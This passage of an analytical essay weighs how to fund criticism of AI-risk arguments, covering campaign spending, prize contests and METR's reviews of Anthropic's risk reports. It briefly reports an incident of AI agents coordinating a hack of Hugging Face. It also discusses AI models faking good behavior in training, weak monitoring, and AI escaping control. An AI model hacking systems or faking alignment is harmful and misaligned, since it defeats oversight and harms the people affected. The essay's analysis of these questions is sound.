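| Leading the Future, on elections | 2026 campaign | $37.6 million | Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* |
| Public First, on elections | 2026 campaign, until shortly before the vote | $23.3 million | Citation Needed's *Public First* |

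Campaign spending by the two sides is closer than people on either side tend to suggest. In the most expensive race, a Democratic primary in New York, supporters of regulation outspent the industry network, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation." Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written a state AI law. Estimates of spending in his support range from $13.2 million, which Citation Needed attributes to Public First, to $19 million, which Fortune (2026) counts for all pro-safety super PACs. Bores lost to a candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety.

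None of these sums measures spending on arguments about catastrophe, and nobody has published what share of the money goes to them. Lobbyists for AI companies also work on data centers, chip exports and antitrust law. If 5% of both the 2025 grants and that year's lobbying money had paid for arguments about how dangerous AI is, the worried side would have had about $18 million and the lobbyists $6.5 million. If the lobbyists' share had been 15% and the grants' share still 5%, the two amounts would have been roughly equal.

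Companies could also spend far more than they do. Anthropic's planned share sale could value it at $2 trillion, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Lobbying disclosures leave out advertising and executives' speeches. They also leave out Build American AI, a nonprofit in the Leading the Future network that campaigns against stricter regulation and doesn't have to name its donors.

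### Companies that warn about their own products

Anthropic supports regulation, so the debate doesn't divide simply into a worried side and an industry side. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Axios reported that many people took this as either a blunder or a way of advertising the company's power.

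The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) reports three critics' explanations for such warnings. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, accuses Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to get regulation that would shut out competitors, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued something similar. The AI critic Gary Marcus thought the companies' talk of a slowdown sounded like marketing before a share sale, meant to calm public anger. The Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarms, but with motives unclear* (2026) suggests that the companies also had political goals before the midterm elections.

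Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues that all the cynical explanations are false. His best evidence is that many of these executives gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. Elon Musk, for example, called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014 (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement*, 2025), nine years before he founded an AI company. The AI researcher David Krueger made the same point to a Canadian parliamentary committee (openparliament.ca), though he allowed that executives may sometimes exaggerate the danger to hype their products.

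The September warning also led Sacks to call for Anthropic to put its share sale on hold until somebody had investigated Coxon's claims, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. A company that wanted only to raise its share price would probably have chosen a less risky way to promote itself.

An executive can believe a warning and still benefit from it, so evidence of sincerity doesn't rule out self-interest. It also doesn't show that the warning is correct. People who found or join a company because they think AI will be enormously powerful are a selected group, as are people who join a safety organization. The leaders of several larger companies, including Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, have mostly dismissed or played down the risk of extinction, and they have their own reasons for doing so.

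### Researchers, lawmakers and readers

Arguments about AI risk on effective altruist forums lean heavily toward concern. One skeptic looked through a year of articles that the editors of the movement's main forum had promoted and found none by a skeptic of AI risk. The motivation gap matters most on these forums because many of the people who later work on AI safety or advise donors learned the arguments there.

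Companies have far more lobbyists in Congress than the groups that worry about extinction, but lawmakers hear from both. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, about half aimed at reducing harm. The Next Web reported that after the September warning, Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell," while the Pentagon rejected the warning. The industry's lobbying advantage may affect the details of bills, which few voters follow, more than it affects whether lawmakers have heard that AI could be dangerous.

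The press gives extinction warnings plenty of attention, and much of the skepticism it prints is about motives, as in The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch*. Such articles may give readers good reason to distrust a company, but they offer no reason to think AI can't cause a catastrophe. A newspaper could therefore quote a worried researcher and a cynical critic in every article without printing any argument that the risk is low.

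No one seems to have counted the arguments that reach each of these audiences, so these judgments rest on examples. The examples do show that an imbalance in what one audience hears doesn't justify spending money on another. A campaign advertisement against regulation, for example, doesn't help anyone find flaws in a technical argument.

### What skeptical arguments rest on

Trötzmüller's interviews and other skeptics' accounts contain dozens of arguments, most of which rest on one of five claims. Evidence since 2022 has affected those claims very differently.

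| Basis | Typical argument | Where it stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of capability | Today's methods only learn statistical patterns and lack an essential ingredient of intelligence | Mostly overtaken |
| Slow diffusion | AI needs chips, electricity, money and human cooperation, so it can't transform the world quickly | Partly stands |
| Ease of alignment | Modern AI stays within the framework its designers set and won't have the alien goals that early writers imagined | Weakened, but unsettled |
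| Weak multi-step reasoning | The case for catastrophe is a long chain of vague steps | Mostly stands |
| Society's response | People will supervise AI closely and stop it if it misbehaves | Mixed |

In 2022 some interviewees thought that AI couldn't handle a complex question, or that scientists would have to understand the brain before they could build general intelligence. AI has since solved mathematical problems that had defeated specialists for decades, without anyone first explaining the brain. Success in mathematics doesn't test one interviewee's narrower argument that unpredictable events decide most real-world outcomes and so limit what intelligence can achieve there.

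The evidence on how quickly AI is spreading through the economy is mixed. AI companies' revenue has grown very fast, but by the fall of 2026 there were no large effects on employment or economic growth. The limits on chips and power are real, but they delay a danger more than they remove it. A few highly capable systems might also do great harm before most businesses have adopted any.

Events have weakened the claims about both alignment and supervision. Several interviewees expected that a person would always check an AI's plan before anyone carried it out. Coefficient Giving mentions an incident in which, over several days, OpenAI's agents coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is hard to reconcile with close supervision, but it doesn't show that AI systems want to take over the world. Hubinger said that Anthropic still has no plan for controlling superintelligence,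 meaning AI far more capable than people. That is useful evidence about the company's plans but weaker evidence about how hard the problem is.

The public has reacted to AI much as skeptics predicted, though not always to the danger in question. In November 2026, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. Opposing data centers can slow AI development, but it is an imprecise substitute for stopping a dangerous system.

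The objection to multi-step reasoning has weakened the least. One version is that an arbitrarily capable AI might well be dangerous, but that we can infer little from this about systems in the next ten years, whose dangers may first appear in limited forms. Incidents such as the hack fit both this view and the view that worse is coming.

Skeptics who think a catastrophe would require several steps can change their minds about one step and still end up with a low estimate. In Teshi's example from the eight-week debate, five steps with a 50% chance each gave a total risk of about 3%. If new evidence convinces such a skeptic that the first step, very capable AI, is 95% likely, the total rises only to about 6%. A second change of the same size, perhaps about alignment, would bring it to 11%. So events since 2022 should have made this skeptic noticeably more worried, but not enough to agree with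 people who put the risk at 25%.

### Biased search or sound conclusion?

People who worry about AI risk have a strong reply, that their side has more arguments because it is right. Scientists who feared for the ozone layer were right, and they were also more motivated than people who doubted the danger. Defenders of evolution have produced far more good arguments than creationists, and nobody should fund creationists to balance the debate.

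Surveys of people outside the worried community give this reply some support. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. So worry about AI is not limited to people with a financial interest. But the researchers may have drawn on the same one-sided set of arguments, in which case their agreement doesn't show that the missing arguments are weak.

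It would be better to choose people without regard to their opinion, pay them to study the question for a long time, and see whether their views converge. The eight-week debate came close to this. Its skeptics stayed skeptical, but they had begun with low estimates.

Statements that go against a speaker's known bias would also help, as they did in the urn experiment. A safety researcher who concluded that the risk was tiny, or a chip company's chief executive who concluded that it was large, would deserve particular attention.

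One could also estimate how many objections nobody has found, using a method that biologists use to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose two teams search independently for good objections to the case for AI risk. One finds 12, the other finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 8, or 15, and the teams have found 14 of them, so the search is nearly complete. If only 2 are on both lists, the estimated total is 60, and the teams have found 20.

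Trötzmüller's interviews can't be used for this estimate because he didn't record how many people made each argument. The method also tends to underestimate the total number of objections. Obvious objections turn up in every search, and teams that have read the same forums will think of the same things, so their lists overlap more than they should. A result suggesting that many objections are missing would therefore be more trustworthy than one suggesting that the search is nearly finished.

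## How should money for AI risk skepticism be spent, if at all?

In 2022 and 2023, donors who were spending heavily on AI risk paid for three contests that invited people to show them where they were wrong. Two were entirely about AI, and the one with the largest prizes collapsed before awarding anything.

### Two contests with FTX money

The Future Fund was a charitable fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In September 2022 Nick Beckstead, who worked there, published his probabilities about AI and offered large prizes to anyone whose analysis changed them.

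| Claim | Beckstead's probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity will lose control of it and die out or lose most of its potential | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI will arrive by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI will arrive by 2100 | 60% | 30% | No such prize |

The Fund would pay for arguments in either direction, but skeptics of the risk had the easier target. Moving someone from 15% to 3% takes evidence that shifts the odds by a factor of 5.7, while moving them from 15% to 75% takes a factor of 17. The Fund also offered $200,000 for the best critique of each position, even if it persuaded nobody there.

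Beckstead acknowledged that entrants might doubt that people who had already spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk would admit this was a mistake. He therefore arranged for superforecasters to review some of the most popular entries independently. If they thought an entrant deserved one of the largest prizes and the Fund disagreed, the Fund would still pay at least $200,000. Nobody learned whether this would work, because FTX filed for bankruptcy that November. The Fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead wrote that entrants were very unlikely to be paid.

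FTX money also paid for a smaller contest. *Announcing a contest* (Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad, 2022) invited criticism of anything in effective altruism and asked the judges how far each entry had changed their minds about something important. The judges, several of whom worked for the movement's own organizations, gave 31 of the 341 entries a total of $120,000.

Few of the winning entries were about AI. Jennifer Lin won $20,000 for a review of Ajeya Cotra's model of when AI might transform the economy. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament rejected that model's result. Lin questioned whether the AI designs of 2022 could be developed into AGI, which is a reason to trust the model's dates less but not an argument that AI is safe.

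The clearest effect on a funder came from an entry that won only $1,000. Three researchers reworked an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell of how much good deworming children does. GiveWell agreed that it should allow more for the benefits fading over time, and replied that doing so earlier would have redirected between $2 million and $8 million in grants. Both sides could see which number was in dispute because the calculation was published, whereas critics of AI risk estimates rarely have anything so definite to correct.

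Another entry argued that relying on money from FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, gave the movement conflicts of interest that it didn't acknowledge. It won nothing, although one judge later recommended it to readers. FTX collapsed within weeks. A prize would hardly have prevented the collapse, since the essay was about conflicts of interest and not fraud, but the judges had passed over a warning about the contest's own funder.

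### Open Philanthropy's contest

Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, ran the third contest. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) offered six prizes totaling $225,000 for essays on either the chance of AGI by 2043 or the chance that AGI would cause an existential catastrophe if it arrived by 2070. Two-thirds of the score depended on whether an essay raised considerations that changed a judge's beliefs, and one-third on whether it clarified the concepts involved.

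The foundation received 135 entries. Schukraft, in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, lists these winners.

| Prize | Winner | Subject or claim |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | Financial markets do not expect AGI within 30 years |
| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | Human evolution is no evidence that an AI's abilities will suddenly outrun its good behavior |
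| $37,500 | David Wheaton | An AI has less than a 1% chance of learning, by default, to fake good behavior during training |
| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | What comparable events in the past imply about the chance of an AI catastrophe |
| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | AI trained to imitate people is probably safe |
| $25,000 | Alex Bates | How uncertainty about each step affects estimates of AI risk |

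An organizer later confirmed that the winners were more skeptical of AI risk than the foundation was, and said this was unsurprising because the contest had looked for the best challenges to the foundation's view. But the organizer didn't think the essays had collectively moved the judges' views much. Readers asked whether any judge had changed a probability, and why. The foundation had published the range of the judges' probabilities before the contest but gave no new range when it announced the winners.

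The foundation also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000, more than any essayist received, for its report on the 2022 tournament. Schukraft called the report the best recent challenge to the foundation's view of AI. It wasn't a contest entry, and it drew on months of forecasters' work. Open Philanthropy had already recommended $6.3 million in grants for the Institute's research over three years, into 2025. That is many times what the contest cost, though the Institute collects forecasts from people on both sides and isn't a skeptical organization.

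### Should believers be the judges?

All the judges in the 2023 contest worked for Open Philanthropy. Their estimates of the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070 ranged from about 5% to 50%. The median superforecaster said 1% when asked a similar question after the 2022 tournament, so even the least worried judge was probably more worried than most superforecasters.

David Thorstad, commenting on Schukraft and Favaloro's announcement, asked for a broader judging panel. He wrote that a foundation offering a research prize would ordinarily fill at most one or two seats with its own staff and allow at least six months for original work. The 2023 contest closed less than twelve weeks after the announcement. Schukraft replied that the foundation had considered outside judges but wanted to update its own thinking, and that an outsider would find it harder to represent the staff's point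 of view. He also admitted that staff might miss an excellent point from someone with a very different worldview because it came in an unfamiliar style.

Both men had a point, because they wanted the contest to measure different things. If staff decide the grants, it matters what persuades them. But the arguments they are worst at recognizing are also the ones they are most likely to lack. The foundation could have asked a second panel of people who doubt the risk to rank the same finalists separately, and then published both lists. An essay that the doubters ranked first and the staff ranked twentieth would have deserved another look.

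The prize money also limited who was likely to enter. It averaged about $1,670 per entry, which would cover about 17 hours of work for someone who charges $100 an hour. People who enter on those terms mostly want to write the essay anyway. Schukraft and Favaloro partly intended this, since they hoped to bring out work people had already started for the Future Fund's contest.

### What different kinds of funding buy

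Prizes are only one option. Each of the others is likely to go wrong in its own way.

| Way of spending | What it buys | Likely failure | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay prizes | Arguments that people already have or can work out in a few weeks | Entrants write to please the judges | A panel of doubters publishes its own ranking |
| Salaries for several years | Long research by people who already doubt the risk | Researchers stay skeptical to keep their jobs | The funder pays the full term whatever they conclude |
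| Commissioned critiques | Close checking of one argument or document | The client controls what the critic sees or publishes | The contract guarantees publication and a list of anything the client removed |
| Joint studies | A test that both sides accept | The test is so mild that neither side can lose | Each side states beforehand how large a result would change its estimate |
| Bets and scored forecasts | A record of who was right | The questions have little to do with catastrophe | Both sides choose questions on which their forecasts differ widely |

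Multi-year salaries would give skeptics time for new research, which the eight-week debate did not. They would also go to genuine dissenters, who did better in experiments than appointed devil's advocates. But a professional skeptic has as much incentive to stay skeptical as a safety researcher has to stay worried. A guaranteed term weakens that incentive only while it lasts. Adding six months' pay afterward would let someone who had changed their mind admit it and look for other work.

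A commissioned critique may be useful without changing anyone's conclusion. Beckstead relied heavily on a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which estimates the risk by multiplying the probabilities of several steps. Beckstead wrote that other people's reviews of the report had been helpful to varying degrees, but none would have won one of his large prizes.

Joint studies need skeptics who are willing to take part. The forum post *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk* proposed a joint study and warned that it might fail if the participants acted in bad faith or had only thought experiments to argue about. One reader doubted that the organizers would find a competent skeptic who cared enough. Pay would help them recruit one, and so would a narrower question. Wheaton's claim about deception is partly testable, because both sides could agree on how to train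 a small model and write down how often they expect it to fake good behavior.

Bets are hard to use on the main question, extinction, because nobody could collect if it happened, so the skeptic has to pay first. Suppose a skeptic pays a worried person $1,000 now and gets a larger sum back in 14 years if humanity survives. Leaving interest aside, someone who sees a 20% chance of extinction by then should agree to repay up to $1,250, while a skeptic who sees almost no chance should accept anything over about $1,000. The difference between those figures is only 1.6% a year, so two people who agree completely about AI might make the same bet because one of them needs cash. Bets on next year's AI capabilities avoid this problem, but they don't require either side to explain its reasoning, so they may add no arguments.

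### One budget, two designs

Suppose a foundation has $1.5 million, the size of the Future Fund's largest prize, and wants to find important unpublished objections to the case for AI risk. It could hold a contest or hire a small team.

| | Essay contest | Research team |
|---|---|---|
| Main expense, $1.2 million | 24 prizes of $50,000 | Three skeptical researchers for two years, at $200,000 a year each |
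| Judging and replies, $200,000 | Two panels of judges | An arbiter, and opponents who write replies |
| Test on readers, $100,000 | 200 readers | 200 readers |
| Hours of work on objections | 18,000, if 300 people spend 60 hours each | 10,800, at 1,800 hours a year each |

The contest buys more hours, but no entrant works on an objection for more than a couple of weeks. Each researcher on the team could spend a year on each of two projects. If each of the six projects has a 20% chance of producing an important new objection, the team should find 1.2 such objections on average, with a 74% chance of finding at least one. The contest would match that average if one entry in 250 contained such an objection and the judges always recognized it. If the judges recognized only half of them, one entry in 125 would have to contain one.

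We can't tell from the 2023 contest whether one in 250 is realistic. Even if none of its 135 essays contained an important new objection, there would be a 58% chance of that result at that rate.

The contest is therefore better if the missing objections are scattered among outsiders who have never written them down, and the team is better if each objection would take a specialist a year to work out. I would fund the team, because contests have already collected many of the short arguments and AI models can now produce and check more of them cheaply. We would also learn more from the team's failures than from 276 losing essays.

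The foundation could check in three ways whether the money had worked, with the criteria fixed in advance. First, opponents would state in writing which objections were new to them. Second, the 200 readers would estimate the probability of catastrophe before and after reading the best existing material from both sides. Half of them would also read the new work and the replies to it before their second estimate. If the changes in readers' estimates have a standard deviation of 1 in log odds, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect large enough to move someone from 10% to 7%. Third, the researchers and their opponents would forecast the results of experiments due within the two years, and the arbiter would score the forecasts.

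The foundation should treat a rise or a fall in readers' estimates of AI risk as equally successful, because if it counted only a fall as success, it would be paying for advocacy.

### The case against

People who object to funding skeptics can point to tobacco. Cigarette companies also paid for real research by sincere scientists, and the public ended up more confused. A foundation that sincerely wants criticism could have the same effect, because it can't control how others use the work. A lobbyist fighting an AI law would gladly quote a skeptical paper funded by a safety foundation. It would be more convincing than anything AI companies had commissioned, because it would go against its sponsor's known leaning.

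Prizes make this worse because people take them as endorsements. Schukraft warned that the judges didn't agree with everything in the winning essays. But one reader was upset that the list made the foundation look less worried just when the reader thought the problem had become most urgent. Publishing the judges' probabilities beside the winners' names would have prevented some of the confusion.

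AI companies also have their own ways to make people feel better about AI. Google, for example, is among the backers of a $3.5 million XPRIZE for films with optimistic visions of the future. This may be harmless, but it means that optimistic messages about technology already have sponsors. If skeptics lack anything, it is money for careful work, so a foundation should fund research, not campaigns.

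Governments might use the promise of new research as a reason to wait. This worry is serious if they refuse to act until the study is finished, and the sponsor can discourage that by continuing to pay for precautions in the meantime. Many precautions also don't depend on the exact risk estimate. One skeptic in the eight-week debate considered a 1% risk high, and a government that agrees would still have reason to take precautions if an argument lowered its estimate from 20% to 5%.

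A sponsor also risks paying for arguments that are out of date. Half of the 2023 contest was about whether AGI would arrive by 2043, and doubts about AI's capabilities have since weakened more than any other kind of skepticism. The essay on financial markets, for example, described what investors expected in early 2023. A sponsor should ask critics to state what evidence would defeat their argument and to check, before publication, whether it has appeared. That would direct the money to objections that have held up better, such as doubts about long chains of reasoning.

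The best reply to all this is that a funder who hears only from allies can't find out that it is wrong. Beckstead thought it "really possible" that "all of this AI stuff is a misguided sideshow," and wanted to know quickly because hundreds of millions of dollars depended on the answer. Coefficient Giving expected to commit even more in 2026, over $1 billion, to AI safety and related work. If good criticism could move a tenth of one year's money from useless projects to useful ones, that would be worth $100 million, so spending $1.5 million on criticism would break even at a 1.5% chance of success. This calculation leaves out the harm done when people believe bad criticism, which is why the replies and the arbiter are worth paying for.

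Refusing to fund skeptics wouldn't keep doubt about AI risk out of politics, because companies would still pay for arguments that suit them. The foundation would also be less able to tell which of those arguments were good.

### Challenging claims that the risk is low

Companies that describe their own models as safe also need critics. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models up to July 15. It raised its rating of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low," according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company's argument depends on claims such as that its models probably lack strong hidden abilities and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behavior is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes Claude's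 review of the assessment, but Claude is the company's own AI and so hardly an independent reviewer.

METR, the organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Reassurance that depends on the models' limited abilities will stop being valid as they improve.

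The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report but no other internal material, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments. Readers still couldn't check everything, because the public version of Anthropic's report left out examples that had led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

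METR saw far more for its next assessment, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, but readers could see little of what it relied on. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other AI developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR again agreed in a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the risk had been low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

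Invited critics can have some effect. After reviewing Anthropic's previous report, from February, METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public text, and published its original and updated reviews with an account of the differences. But *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but weaker reasons to dismiss its criticism of Anthropic, since friendship would more likely have made the reviews milder.

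Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is more concerned about the secrecy. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control, so an auditor has to rely on judgment. Other researchers can't improve that judgment if they can't see the evidence behind it. A company has a legitimate reason to hide details that would help its rivals, but it could still let a second reviewer, chosen by someone else, see the same material and publish a separate conclusion.

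Critics can also get answers from a company that hasn't hired or invited them. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a long public reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to the critic Nathan Calvin. Amodei defended the company's record but conceded that some of Calvin's examples were mistakes. However, Calvin had only public information, while METR could see directly that the monitoring was weaker than it looked.

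Foundations that think the risk is high could invite the kind of review that Anthropic did. Each would publish its estimate and the reasoning behind it, give a few skeptics access to its internal documents, and ask two separate questions: whether the estimate is about right, and whether the foundation's evidence supports it.
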